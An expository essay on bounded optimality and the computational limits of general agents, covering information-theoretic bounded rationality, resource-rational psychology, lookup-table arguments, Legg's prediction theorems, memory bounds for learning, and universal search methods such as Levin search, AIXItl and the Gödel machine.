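Russell and Subramanian's definition requires a detailed description of the machine. *Information-theoretic bounded rationality* replaces that description with a single number. The agent starts from a default policy p0, which gives the probability of each action before any deliberation, and moves to a new policy p that maximises

Σ p(x) U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log( p(x) / p0(x) )

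The first term is expected utility. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits (or in a similar unit, depending on the logarithm) how far the new policy is from the default. The number β determines how much utility each bit costs. The solution is

p(x) ∝ p0(x) exp(βU(x))

so each action keeps its default weight, multiplied by a factor that grows with its utility. When β is zero the agent follows its default, and as β increases it comes closer to always choosing the best action.

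Take four actions, one worth 1 and three worth 0, with a default probability of 25% each. If exp(β) = 9, the best action has nine times the weight of each of the others. The agent chooses it 9 times out of 12, or 75% of the time, and the divergence from the default is 0.79 bits. At this β each bit costs about 0.32 units of utility:

| Policy | Expected utility | Divergence | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
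| Keep to the default | 0.25 | 0 bits | 0 | 0.25 |
| Choose the best action 75% of the time | 0.75 | 0.79 bits | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Always choose the best action | 1 | 2 bits | 0.63 | 0.37 |

It is therefore better for this agent to make some mistakes than to pay for certainty.

Ortega and colleagues derive the logarithmic cost from a search that narrows a large set of options to a smaller one. They assume that the cost depends only on the fraction that remains, rises as that fraction shrinks, and adds up over successive stages. Only a logarithm satisfies all three assumptions. For example, narrowing eight options to one takes three halvings, so it has three times the cost of one halving. Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, had derived the same trade-off from an earlier set of axioms.

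An agent can follow the formula without calculating any of these costs. It draws actions at random from its default policy until it accepts one. It always accepts the best action, and is less likely to accept others the further their utility falls below the best. In the example, it would accept a worthless action one time in nine. Each draw has a one-in-three chance of ending the search, so the agent makes three draws on average. It ends up with the best action 75% of the time. The agent has to know the highest utility available, but not which action provides it. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) similarly describes an agent that tries to maximise ordinary utility and runs out of resources partway. To an outside observer, the agent appears to have been weighing utility against information costs.

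The number of options matters less than the proportion that are good. With four million actions, of which a million were worth 1, the agent would still need only three draws. But if only one action in a million were good and the default policy weighted all actions equally, it would take about 750,000 draws to reach the same 75%. A good default policy therefore saves a great deal of search, much as a good prior saves observations.

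*Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty* (2019) treats this theory as the case of bounded optimality in which the costs are informational. That makes the mathematics simple, but a divergence in bits is a poor guide to running time. Evaluating a chess move may take a microsecond or a month, but the formula gives the same cost if the agent's final choice probabilities are the same. Someone has to choose β to reflect the difference in time, and the theory gives no method for deriving it from a description of the hardware.

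### People as machines with limited resources

If evolution and learning have adapted the human mind to its limits, bounded optimality should help predict how people think. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) turns this idea into a method. The researcher describes the problem a mental ability solves, lists the basic operations the mind might use and the resources each requires, and works out which procedure gives the best expected result after subtracting a penalty for the resources used. The researcher then compares this procedure with what people do and, if the two differ, revises the assumptions and repeats the process.

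One test concerns anchoring, people's tendency to keep their estimates too close to their first guess. Stopping early may be sensible if each adjustment to the guess takes time, although psychologists have usually regarded anchoring as an error. If it is sensible, people should adjust less when the penalty for time is higher and more when the penalty for error is higher. Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and Goodman (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, asked people online to predict when a passenger would catch a bus, after showing them a timetable and ten earlier departures. Of 30 people recruited, 24 understood the task well enough to be included. Each prediction could earn up to 100 points. In some rounds participants lost 30 points per second, in some they lost 10 points per unit of error, and in others they lost points for both or for neither.

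The participants' predictions behaved as if they had started from a delay of about 7.5 minutes and moved part of the way towards the true time:

| | No charge for error | Charge for error |
|---|---|---|
| No charge for time | 43.6% of the way | 57.8% |
| Charge for time | 19.6% | 42.5% |

On average, charging for time cut the adjustment from 50.7% to 31.0%, and charging for error raised it from 31.6% to 50.1%. The true time was partly random, so even a perfect forecaster could not have adjusted the whole way. The differences between conditions are therefore more informative than the percentages themselves, and they are in the direction the theory predicts. However, many theories predict that people will hurry when they are charged for time, and the researchers inferred the 7.5-minute starting point from the answers instead of observing it. In a second experiment they supplied the starting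 points, and charging for time and error had the same effects.

In planning tasks that Lieder and Griffiths review, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between the quality of a decision and the time it took, though their planning steps matched those of the optimal strategy only about 55% of the time. In simple visual judgments, people seem to gather more evidence than is optimal, so limited resources do not explain every departure from the ideal.

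One objection is that the method makes it too easy to call behaviour optimal. If researchers may keep revising which operations the model allows and how much time or effort each takes until the model fits, they can probably find limits under which almost any habit is the best one. Ortega and colleagues point out more generally that, for any policy, one can construct an objective that it maximises. The method is informative only when independent evidence fixes the time and effort or when the model predicts something new. Some models have made new predictions. For low-stakes bets in which one outcome was much more likely than the others, an automatic search found that the best procedure was to check the payoffs for that outcome alone and take the first bet that paid enough. A later experiment found that people use this procedure for such bets. Lieder and Griffiths present the approach as a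 tool for building models and say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

### Finding the program, choosing the problems and moving the limits

A finite set of programs has a best member, but nobody can find it by testing 2^(2^26) candidates. Russell and Subramanian concede that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve beyond very simple machines. Even for the mail sorter, an algorithm that learns about the deadline distribution only by querying it can need exponentially many queries in the worst case. Lieder and Griffiths reply that people never have to solve this problem themselves, because evolution, childhood development and learning have already solved much of it. That explains why a person can use a good procedure without being able to derive it, but it does not show that evolution found the best one, or that training could find a comparable program for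 a computer in a reasonable time. Bounded optimality sets a limit for each machine, and how close any search can get to that limit is a separate problem. Easy cases are more encouraging. If the sorter's designers learn its procedures from examples instead of starting with perfect ones, then with high probability the loss is at most the error in the procedures plus twice the error in estimating their quality.

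The definition also lets the designer choose the set of environments E. If E contains only chess tournaments, the bounded-optimal program is a chess specialist, and nothing in the definition favours general intelligence. E could include all computable environments, weighted by simplicity as Legg and Hutter did, but the weights would again depend on the choice of reference machine. A narrower E avoids this but may leave out something the agent will meet. Lieder and Griffiths partly address the problem by asking which procedure is best given the information about its environment that the agent has from experience and evolution. This is more realistic, but an agent with misleading experience could do badly and still count as resource-rational.

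A different objection is that agents can change some of their own limits. Musslick and Masís, in *Pushing the Bounds of Bounded Optimality and Rationality*, write this as

B(t+1) = L(c(t), B(t), E)

where B stands for the agent's limits, c for the mental operations it performs now, and L for the effect of learning. People who practise two tasks can learn to keep them apart in the brain and then do both at once. People can also hold more in working memory by grouping items, at some cost in precision. Musslick and Masís argue that certain limits are themselves the result of a good trade-off. A brain that uses the same circuits for several tasks learns them faster but has trouble doing them simultaneously. This may be why nobody can follow two conversations at once, despite having billions of neurons that work in parallel.

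The objection is serious for psychologists who treat a measured memory span as a fixed part of the machine. Russell and Subramanian's definition can accommodate much of it, because a program that practises, regroups its memories or rewrites parts of itself is still one of the programs in L_M, and its score can cover its whole life. An hour of practice then counts as a loss now and a gain later. They acknowledged that learning makes the analysis harder, since an agent with too little memory may never settle on one best configuration and may have to keep rewriting itself as conditions change. An agent that can buy a faster processor is harder to fit in, because M then changes while the program runs.

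## How large must a general agent be?

An agent needs space for its initial program and for the working memory it fills as it runs. The largest possible program is a table that lists a reply to every history the agent could encounter. Block used such a table in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to argue about what intelligence is.

Block argued against a refined version of the Turing Test. In the standard test, a judge types remarks to a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. But human judges are easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of a few hundred lines that looked for words such as "father" and returned stock questions, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore examined a version without a judge, in which a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to give sensible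 replies to any series of remarks.

He then imagined a machine that does this for an hour using only stored replies. Its programmers write a sensible reply to every possible opening remark, then to everything the judge might type next, and so on, forming a branching tree. The machine finds the branch that matches the conversation so far and prints the reply stored there. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2011) quote the verdict that it has "the intelligence of a juke-box", because its programmers thought of every clever remark beforehand.

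Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. He didn't require the processing to be human, and would call Martians with quite different minds intelligent. A reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the lookup table lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner workings. Both sides use "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason. Legg and Hutter use it to mean performance, so under their definition the problem with the table is its size.

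### Why nobody could build the table

The computer scientists Stuart Shieber and Scott Aaronson have both made this point. Suppose each observation is a single bit. After 1,000 observations there are 2^1000 possible histories, or about 10^301, and the lookup table needs an entry for each. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Even if it could store 10^120 bits, as the physicist Seth Lloyd estimated, the table would no longer fit after about 400 observations. English text carries about one bit per letter, so 400 bits is about 70 words, or half a minute of speech.

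Compression can make very few of these tables small enough to store. If each reply is also one bit, there are about 2 to the power 10^301 different policies for 1,000 observations. A machine with room for a program of 10^15 bits can run any one of only about 2 to the power 10^15 programs, and each program produces only one policy. Almost every policy therefore needs a longer program than any physical agent could store. The exceptions are policies with enough pattern for a short program to compute each reply when it is needed.

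None of this refutes Block, who needed only a conceivable machine, but it does bear on real ones. If a room-sized machine keeps up a sensible conversation for an hour on topics its makers couldn't foresee, it isn't reading from a complete table. Shieber argued that passing the test, together with a reasonable limit on size, is good evidence of a general capacity to respond. That seems right, though it leaves open what the compact program contains, and in particular whether it must include a world model. Partial tables are still useful, as in chess programs, which store long lists of openings and compute the rest.

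### How complex must a good predictor be?

Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) shows how short a program that replaces the table can be for a simple task, predicting the next bit of an endless sequence. It considers only sequences that some program can generate, and gives the predictor unlimited time, memory and data. Legg counts a sequence as learned if the predictor makes no mistakes after some point. The predictor must itself be a program that always returns an answer, which excludes Solomonoff's ideal predictor, on which AIXI is based, because no computer can run it.

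The main step is to construct a sequence of bits that makes any given predictor wrong every time. The first bit is the opposite of what the predictor outputs before it has seen anything, and each later bit is the opposite of what it outputs after seeing the bits so far.

One simple predictor always bets on whichever bit has been more common so far, and on 0 after a tie. The recipe defeats it with the alternating sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. A second predictor bets on 0 twice and then repeats the bit from two places back. It predicts the alternating sequence correctly from the third bit on, but the recipe defeats it with 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0. A predictor that guesses at random does at best about as well as a coin toss, because the recipe can estimate which bit the predictor is less likely to choose and write that one.

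A program for the defeating sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a short instruction to flip its answers. The sequence's Kolmogorov complexity therefore exceeds the predictor's by at most some constant c. Now suppose that a predictor p learns every sequence of complexity up to n. It does not learn the sequence that the recipe builds from it, so that sequence must have a complexity above n. Putting the two facts together gives

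n < K(sequence) ≤ K(p) + c

and so K(p) > n − c. If the flipping instruction took 100 bits, a predictor that learned everything up to a million bits would need at least 999,900 bits of its own.

This bound is almost exact, because Legg also describes a predictor of about n bits that can learn to predict every sequence generated by a program of up to n bits. It runs all such programs in parallel and bases its predictions on those that produce output forever. It can't determine which programs these are, but it only needs their number, h, which is built in. It waits until h programs have produced enough output, then follows the first one that agrees with the sequence so far. Early on it may choose a program that later stops, but eventually only programs that keep producing output remain. For n = 1,000, writing down h takes about 1,021 bits, so the whole predictor might fit in a few kilobytes.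 However, it would have to run some 10^301 programs, and no general method exists for finding h.

Measured by storage alone, the requirement is therefore modest. It also depends heavily on requiring the predictor to learn every sequence below a given level of complexity. For example, a predictor that always answers 0 learns a sequence of a million random bits followed by zeros forever, even though that sequence has a complexity of about a million. Legg extends the result to agents that act for reward, since they have to predict which actions will bring it.

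### What no one can prove about it

By Legg's other theorem, above some level of complexity, a consistent system of axioms cannot prove that any particular program learns every sequence up to that level, even though such programs exist. The argument follows Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved.

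Suppose such a proof existed for n = 1,000,000. A search program could list every proof in the system until it came to one that certified some predictor p for this n, and then output p. The program has to contain the axioms, the listing procedure and the number n. Storing n takes about 30 bits, so if everything else takes 1,000 bits, p has a complexity of at most 1,030 bits. But a predictor this powerful must have a complexity of close to a million bits, so no such proof exists.

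Legg estimates that for reasonable systems m is around 1,000. A related limit makes a threshold of this order plausible. The busy beaver number for k is the longest that a Turing machine with k states can run on a blank tape before stopping. In 2016 Aaronson and Adam Yedidia showed that the standard axioms of set theory cannot settle its value for k = 8,000. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, reports that a rapid series of AI-assisted improvements brought k down to 230. A machine with 230 states takes about 4,600 bits to write out in full, so there are programs of a few thousand bits whose behaviour the standard axioms cannot settle.

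Legg concludes from his first theorem that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental, because the theory behind such complex programs would be too hard to work with. He says his unprovability theorem goes further and shows that mathematics cannot find the most powerful predictors even in principle. Development may well become mainly experimental, but the unprovability theorem adds little support for that forecast, because the unprovable statement covers every sequence up to complexity n, including sequences that no physical process could generate. For Legg's own n-bit predictor, we have a proof that some value of h works but no proof of which one. Guarantees about narrower classes of sequences may still be provable, and the same paper contains a good one.

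### Must capable agents be inscrutable?

Legg proves that a single small predictor learns to predict every sequence for which some program, from some point on, produces the nth bit within 2^n steps. After seeing n bits, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each, discards those that disagree with the sequence, and predicts the next bit using the first remaining program in a fixed order. It can fail only on sequences that are extremely slow to compute. At 10^18 steps a second, 2^100 steps, the limit for the 100th bit, would take about 40,000 years. The predictor stays the same length however complex the sequence is, which counts against some readers' view that Legg's first theorem means AI systems will inevitably become harder to understand as they become more capable.

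But this predictor is very slow. After only 30 bits, it takes about 2^62 steps to produce its next answer, or nearly 150 years at a billion steps a second.

Length matters again once the predictor has to be quick. Legg points out that his argument carries over to measures of complexity that include running time. Flipping one bit takes almost no work, so generating each bit of the defeating sequence takes about as long as running the predictor. A predictor that must keep pace with the processes around it, and learn every such process of up to n bits, therefore needs about n bits itself. A small program can avoid this only by running much more slowly than its surroundings. This is some reason to expect capable agents to be large, but not a strong one, since a real agent meets only a few of the possible sequences.

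The size of these agents doesn't settle whether they must be inscrutable, because Kolmogorov complexity measures a program's length, which is a poor guide to how easily a person can follow it. A telephone directory holds millions of bits, and anyone can read it. The predictor with h built in might fit in a few kilobytes, but nobody could check that its one crucial number was right.

The theorem also applies to the predictor before it has seen any data. In a trained AI system, most of the stored numbers come from the data, and the program that learned them may be quite short. Those numbers may be very hard to interpret, but the only way to find out is to examine them.

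### Learning with a small memory

An agent has to store what it learns, so the next question is how much working memory learning requires. Raz (2016), in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory*, proved the first substantial lower bound on this memory. The bound is for a problem called *parity learning*, which can be described with a panel of n switches and a lamp. Some unknown subset of the switches is live. In each trial, every switch is set up or down at random, and the lamp lights if an odd number of live switches are up. The learner sees each trial's switch settings and lamp only once, and has to work out which switches are live.

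With three switches it is easy. Say the lamp lights when 1 and 2 are up, lights when 2 and 3 are up, and stays dark when all three are up. Between the first trial and the third only switch 3 moved, and the lamp changed, so 3 is live. The second trial then shows that 2 is not live, and the first that 1 is. A learner can do the same with more switches by treating each trial as an equation and combining the equations, but it has to store them. The alternative is to store a single candidate subset, test it on new trials until it fails, and move on to the next. For 1,000 switches the two methods compare as follows:

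| Method | Memory | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Combine trials as equations | about 250,000 bits | a little over 1,000 |
| Test one subset after another | a little over 1,000 bits | up to about 10^301 |

Jacob Steinhardt, Gregory Valiant and Stefan Wager conjectured that a learner cannot make up for a fairly small memory with a fairly large number of trials, and Raz proved it, with different constants. Any learner with less than n²/25 bits of memory needs a number of trials that grows exponentially with n. For 1,000 switches, n²/25 is 40,000 bits, or 5 kilobytes, which is enough to write down about 40 trials in full.

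The theorem shows how memory must grow with the size of the problem, but it doesn't give a specific number of trials for this case. It guarantees only that the number exceeds 2^(αn) for some positive α. If α were 0.1, a learner below the memory limit would need more than 10^30 trials, but if α were 0.01, the guaranteed minimum would be about 1,000, which is few enough to be practical.

The reason is easiest to see for a learner that stores only equations. To cut the possible subsets from 2^1000 to 2^800, it must hold 200 independent equations. To arrive at any particular set of 200, it needs at least 200 trials that fit that set, and a random trial fits with a probability of at most 2^−600. The probability that 200 random trials all fit is therefore at most 2^−120,000. Even if the learner can wait through 2^100 trials for suitable ones, this rises only to about 2^−100,000. A memory of 40,000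 bits has only 2^40,000 possible states, so it can represent far too few sets to make success likely. Most of Raz's proof goes into showing that a learner that stores something other than equations can't do much better.

### How far the memory bound reaches

Gillat Kol, Raz and Avishay Tal showed in 2017 that the result holds in a weaker form when only a few of the switches are live, and also for learning small decision trees. In 2018 Sumegha Garg, Raz and Tal gave a general condition under which the result holds, roughly that the possible rules are almost unrelated, so that any two agree on about half of all trials.

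Going over the same trials a second or third time does not remove the need for a large memory in parity learning. Garg, Raz and Tal proved in 2019 that a learner making two passes through the data still needs either memory of order n^1.5 or about 2^√n trials. Xin Lyu, Tal, Hongxun Wu and Junzhao Yang strengthened this result in 2023, proving that for any fixed number of passes, the learner needs either memory of order n² or exponentially many trials.

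It is less clear how much this restricts real agents. A machine with a terabyte of memory falls below n²/25 only when there are more than about 14 million switches, and recording a single trial then takes as much space as a photograph. Parity is also unusually hard to learn, because a learner that is right about 999 of the 1,000 switches predicts the lamp no better than a coin flip and so can't tell that it is close. Suppose instead that the lamp's brightness were the number of live switches that are up. The learner could then compare the average brightness with each switch up and with it down. This would take only a few running totals per switch, so its memory would grow in proportion to n rather than n². Much of what people and machines learn seems closer to this second problem, though nobody has shown that all of general intelligence is.

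The bound also assumes that the learner can't revisit a trial unless it has stored it. Raz notes that the known lower bounds are much weaker for a program that can reread its input. Such a program can do a surprising amount with very little memory, especially if it can make random choices. Suppose it must find out whether any route joins two junctions on a map with a million junctions and only two-way roads. It can start at one of the two and wander at random, storing only its present junction and a count of its steps, which take about 80 bits in all. If a route exists, it will almost certainly reach the other junction given enough steps. Recording which junctions it had visited would take a million bits.

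Omer Reingold found a method in 2005 that solves this problem without coin flips and with a similarly small memory. Nobody knew whether the same was possible for every such problem until October 6, 2026, when OpenAI released a proof among the 372 results that Aaronson discusses in *The Mathocalypse*. The theorem is written L = BPL, where L is the class of problems that a program can solve with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, and BPL is the class it can solve with the same memory if it can also flip coins, given polynomial time and a small allowance for error. Randomness therefore doesn't expand the set of problems that can be solved with very little memory, although a program without coin flips may need several times the memory and much more time.

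Random choices can help an agent that has no map to reread. In a building where every junction looks alike, a robot with no memory may circle forever if it follows a fixed rule, but it can get out by turning at random.

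## How much computing time does a universal learner need?

Legg's small predictor shows that a very short program can learn almost anything if its running time is unlimited. Other universal methods use time more efficiently, and we can estimate roughly how much each one needs. Leonid Levin published the oldest of these in 1973.

### Levin search

Levin search works on any problem whose answers are quick to check. For example, anyone can check the proposed factors of a number by multiplying them, or a proposed proof by going through it line by line. Levin search runs every possible program side by side, checks each output, and stops at the first correct answer, so it needs no insight into the problem.

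A program of l bits gets a fraction 2^−l of the computing time, so every extra bit halves its share. On a single processor, the search proceeds in phases. In phase i, each program of up to i bits restarts from the beginning and runs for 2^(i−l) steps. In phase 10, for example, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 10-bit program gets one. Phase i takes at most 2^i steps in total, provided that no program is the beginning of a longer one.

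Suppose a 30-bit program solves the problem, and that running it and checking its answer takes 1,000 steps. It gets enough time in phase 40, and by then the search has used about 2 × 10^12 steps. Apart from a small factor like this 2, the total cost is 2^l times the number of steps that the successful program needs:

| Length of the program | Steps for the search | Time at a billion steps a second |
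|---|---|---|
| 30 bits | 10^12 | 18 minutes |
| 60 bits | 10^21 | 37,000 years |
| 100 bits | 10^33 | 4 × 10^16 years |

A hundred bits is only about a dozen typed characters.

Theorists still call Levin search optimal because the factor 2^l does not grow with the size of the problem. If a fast way to factor large numbers exists, Levin search is already as fast, except for a constant factor. Schmidhuber (2003) estimates in *Gödel Machines* that this constant factor is typically far above 10^1000. A factor of 10^1000 corresponds to a program of about 415 bytes, or a few lines of code.

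Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, doubts that the constant has to be so large. He argues that human brains evolved for jumping about in trees, yet people prove Fermat's theorem, so they must have an efficient and fairly universal way of guessing. Each extra bit in an idea's description doubles the time needed to find it, so this would require an internal language in which useful ideas are very short. Levin suspects that people have such a language because they largely agree on what is neat and what is cumbersome, though he admits that this is only a feeling. He poses the formal version as an open problem about a standard search task, coloring the points of a network with three colors so that no two linked points match. The question is whether any algorithm for this task is so fast that no other is ten times faster on any infinite set of networks.

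The argument from brains is only suggestive, because mathematicians do not start from nothing. Levin notes that such proofs are the collective work of many people with a huge literature to draw on. A step that is short for someone who knows this literature could be very long in any language that evolution might have built into the brain.

Levin search also depends on being able to check a candidate solution quickly. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) adapts the search to tasks and policies that involve chance, where a single trial is weak evidence because a bad policy can succeed by luck. The problem is worse for an agent that tries to maximise its reward over its whole lifetime because, as Schmidhuber points out, testing one program would take the agent's entire life and leave no time to test another.

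### Hutter's fastest algorithm

For some well-defined problems the obvious check is as slow as the original task. Someone who wants to verify the product of two large tables of numbers, for example, might simply multiply them again. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, replaced the check with a proof. His algorithm starts from any program that solves the problem, however slowly, and divides its time among three activities:

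- It spends 10% going through all possible proofs, looking for any that show that some other program always gives the same results within a stated time limit.
- It spends 10% calculating what those time limits are for the present input.
- It spends 80% running whichever program has the lowest limit so far, first for one step, then for two, four, eight and so on, until the program finishes.

For every program p with such a proof, the total time on input x is at most

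5 × t(x) + d × (time needed to calculate t(x)) + c

where t(x) is the time limit for p, and c and d depend on p but not on x. So the algorithm is at most about five times slower than the best provably correct program on large inputs, even if nobody has discovered that program yet. Some problems have no fastest program at all, only an endless series of faster ones, by a theorem of Manuel Blum. Hutter gets around this by ignoring programs that lack a proof.

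The exponential computing time is now in the constants. The constant c roughly doubles with each bit of the proof, so a proof of 1,000 bits, about 125 typed characters, makes c larger than 10^300. It is added to the running time only once, and in theory a large enough input makes it negligible, but no computer could ever hold or process such an input. On any real input, the program the algorithm was given would finish before the algorithm switched to another. Because of the restarts and the time spent on proofs, the algorithm could take up to five times as long as running that program directly. Hutter calls his bounds on the constants "tremendous" and offers the paper partly as a warning against notation that hides them.

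### AIXItl: a vote among all short policies

An agent in an unknown environment has no exact specification it can use to prove that a policy is right. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, therefore designed AIXItl to choose among policies by their guaranteed reward. Its three settings are the maximum length l of a policy's program, the program's maximum number of steps t per action, and the maximum length of a proof.

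Each candidate program must output both an action and an estimate of the future reward it will earn. Before acting, AIXItl goes through every string up to the maximum proof length and keeps the programs it can prove never overestimate their own reward. Without this test, AIXItl would always choose the action of a program that estimated a million points every time. AIXItl then drops programs longer than l. In each cycle, it runs each remaining program for up to t steps, takes the action with the highest estimate, and waits for the next observation.

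AIXItl's optimality follows almost directly. In every cycle, it acts on an estimate at least as high as that of any program within the three limits, and the proofs ensure that no estimate exceeds the reward expected under the Solomonoff prior. Because that prior depends on the choice of reference machine, so does the result. There are other gaps, most of which Hutter points out. A program that acts brilliantly but cannot prove a good estimate will lose to a mediocre one that can. Control may also pass from one program to another halfway through a plan, which the second program will usually have difficulty continuing.

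There are about 2^l programs of up to l bits, and each may run for t steps, so a cycle takes on the order of t·2^l steps. With policies of up to 100 bits and 1,000 steps, the parcel robot would need about 10^33 steps for every grasp, whereas Levin search takes that long only once per problem. With policies of up to 1,000 bytes, the factor 2^l is about 10^2408. The search for proofs before the first action takes even longer, because a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program.

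Hutter also considered a simpler design, which averages over all environments that short, fast programs can compute and then plans by exhaustive search. It avoids the proofs, but it would be sure to match only other agents that plan exhaustively. Such agents play chess very badly when given a reasonable time per move.

### Can a computer approach AIXI at all?

Leike and Hutter investigated whether any program, including AIXItl with its three limits raised, can get arbitrarily close to AIXI. They call a quantity *limit computable* if a program can keep revising its answer until it settles on the right one, even if nobody can tell when this has happened.

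They proved that AIXI as Hutter originally defined it, with an endless life and discounted rewards, is not limit computable, at least for some reference machines. One difficulty is that actions can tie. Suppose pressing left and pressing right both have an expected reward of exactly 0.5. A program that improves its estimates forever might put left ahead after a million steps and right ahead after two million, and never settle. Either action would do, but the program cannot establish that they are tied. Ties stop mattering if the agent may choose any action whose expected reward is within some margin of the best, such as 0.01. It can then keep its current choice until another action is clearly ahead, and it will eventually stop switching.

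The other difficulty is that the original formula for expected reward counts only futures in which the environment keeps producing observations forever. Leike and Hutter replaced it with a formula that adds up rewards step by step. With both changes, they obtained a near-optimal version of AIXI that is limit computable.

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, treats limit computability as a minimum requirement for any ideal of a perfect agent, since a model that no computation can approach is useless in practice. But the requirement is very weak, because it doesn't limit how long a program takes to settle on an answer. A robot that must act every second would usually have to act on an answer that was still changing.

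### The speed prior

The Solomonoff prior gives a program of l bits the weight 2^−l, however long it runs. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* objects that this amounts to assuming that whatever process computes the data has unlimited resources. Schmidhuber's speed prior instead gradually reduces a program's weight as it runs longer, and AIXItl stops every program at a fixed time.

*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) compares Schmidhuber's prior with a new one. If a program of l bits takes t steps to produce the data, the new prior gives it the weight 2^−l / t, and Schmidhuber's gives it roughly 2^−2l / t. For example, if a 20-bit program produces the data in 2^30 steps and a 30-bit program produces it in 2^10 steps, the Solomonoff prior favors the shorter program by 1,024 to 1. The new prior favors the faster one by 1,024 to 1, and Schmidhuber's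 gives them about equal weight.

A computer can calculate both speed priors to any accuracy, which is impossible for the Solomonoff prior. Both also make few mistakes when predicting a sequence that some program generates in polynomial time: the number grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length. For sequences that involve chance, Filan and colleagues proved a similar guarantee for their own prior but not for Schmidhuber's.

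In the worst case, the method for computing Schmidhuber's prior takes time exponential in the length of the data, and the method for the new prior takes doubly exponential time. If the data come from a fast program, computing Schmidhuber's prior takes only polynomial time, but the bound on that time contains a factor of 2^(2l), where l is the program's length in bits. For a 100-bit program, this factor is about 10^60.

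No method can compute either prior in polynomial time on all data. If one could, a computer could use Legg's trick of writing down the opposite of every prediction to generate a contrary sequence in polynomial time. The predictor would then have to make few mistakes on that sequence and also be wrong every time. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) traces the argument to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. By the same argument, a predictor that learns all computable sequences cannot be computable, and one that learns all polynomial-time sequences cannot run in polynomial time. A universal learner therefore has to be slower than some of the processes it can learn to predict.

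### The Gödel machine

Levin search and AIXItl never improve their own methods, so they are as wasteful on the thousandth problem as on the first. Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine* can rewrite any part of itself, including the program it uses to search for proofs. It begins with that program, an ordinary program for acting in its environment, and axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its goal and whatever its designers know about the environment. When the search finds a proof that a rewrite would bring more expected reward than leaving the code alone, the machine carries out the rewrite.

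Schmidhuber proves that, if the axioms are true, every such rewrite is globally optimal, meaning that making it now is better than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative. The proof is short because the option of leaving the code alone already includes every rewrite the searcher might find later. The proof does not guarantee that the machine will ever find a useful rewrite.

Unlike the earlier methods, a Gödel machine can get rid of a huge constant. For example, it might start out as AIXItl in an environment where pressing a lever always earns the highest reward. AIXItl would earn nothing during its immense search for proofs. With suitable axioms, a Gödel machine could find a short proof that it should abandon that search and press the lever.

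The machine still has to find its first proof, which it does with a form of Levin search over programs that write proofs. This is better than trying proofs in order of length, because a 50-bit program may write out a repetitive proof of 10,000 bits. But the search time still doubles with each extra bit of program. Schmidhuber also accepts that the machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove, and adds that where no proof exists, humans cannot do much either. He seems to dismiss the problem too quickly, since engineers regularly adopt changes that have done well in tests without proving anything about them.

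### If complexity were easy to estimate

These long running times all come from methods that try programs more or less blindly, and a cleverer method might avoid them. *Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025) gives a condition under which such a method exists. The condition concerns *time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string within t steps. Unlike ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, it can be computed by running every candidate program for t steps, but this again takes exponential time.

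A universal learner can be built if some fast algorithm can estimate a string's time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity. The estimate must be at least the string's ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, and may exceed the time-bounded complexity by only a small logarithmic term. The learner can then predict the output of every program, including programs that make random choices. It uses part of the data seen so far as background information, and predicts how the rest will continue by favoring short, fast programs that can draw on that background.

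If the source is a program of s bits, the learner's probabilities are within ε of the true ones in at least a fraction 1 − δ of rounds on average, once the number of rounds is of the order of s/(ε²δ). For a 1,000-bit source, with ε and δ both 10%, this is about a million rounds, times some constant. The bound on running time no longer includes the factor 2^s, but it is polynomial in t^(1/δ), where t is the number of steps the source takes. In this example the bound is at least t^10, which is 10^30 for a source that takes 1,000 steps.

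Whether the assumption holds is closely tied to *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse for typical inputs. Multiplying two large primes is thought to be one, because nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. The RSA cipher relies on this difficulty, and Hutter uses it to contrast AIXI with a real agent. The rule for decoding RSA messages has a short description, so AIXI could learn it from very few observations. But anyone without the secret primes would have to factor the product, which makes the rule extremely slow to apply.

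Fast universal prediction that works for most sources is possible if and only if one-way functions do not exist. Russell Impagliazzo and Levin outlined this general connection in 1990, and Hirahara and Nanashima worked it out in 2023. If one-way functions do exist, a fast program can use one with a short random key to generate a long sequence that no fast predictor can guess noticeably better than a coin toss. A predictor with unlimited time could try every key and would soon be right almost every time.

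The learner in the 2025 result works for every source, not just for most. But the result's assumption also implies that one-way functions do not exist. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most computer scientists expect that they do, and nearly all modern encryption depends on them. If they exist, no fast learner is universal, even in the weaker sense of handling most sources. A fast learner could still do well on the sources it encounters.

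### What can replace the search

A universal method can be written as a short program. The length of AIXItl's program grows only with the logarithm of its three limits, so raising all of them from a thousand to a million adds roughly 30 bits. A program this short contains almost no information about which policies are worth trying, which is why its computing time includes the factor 2^l.

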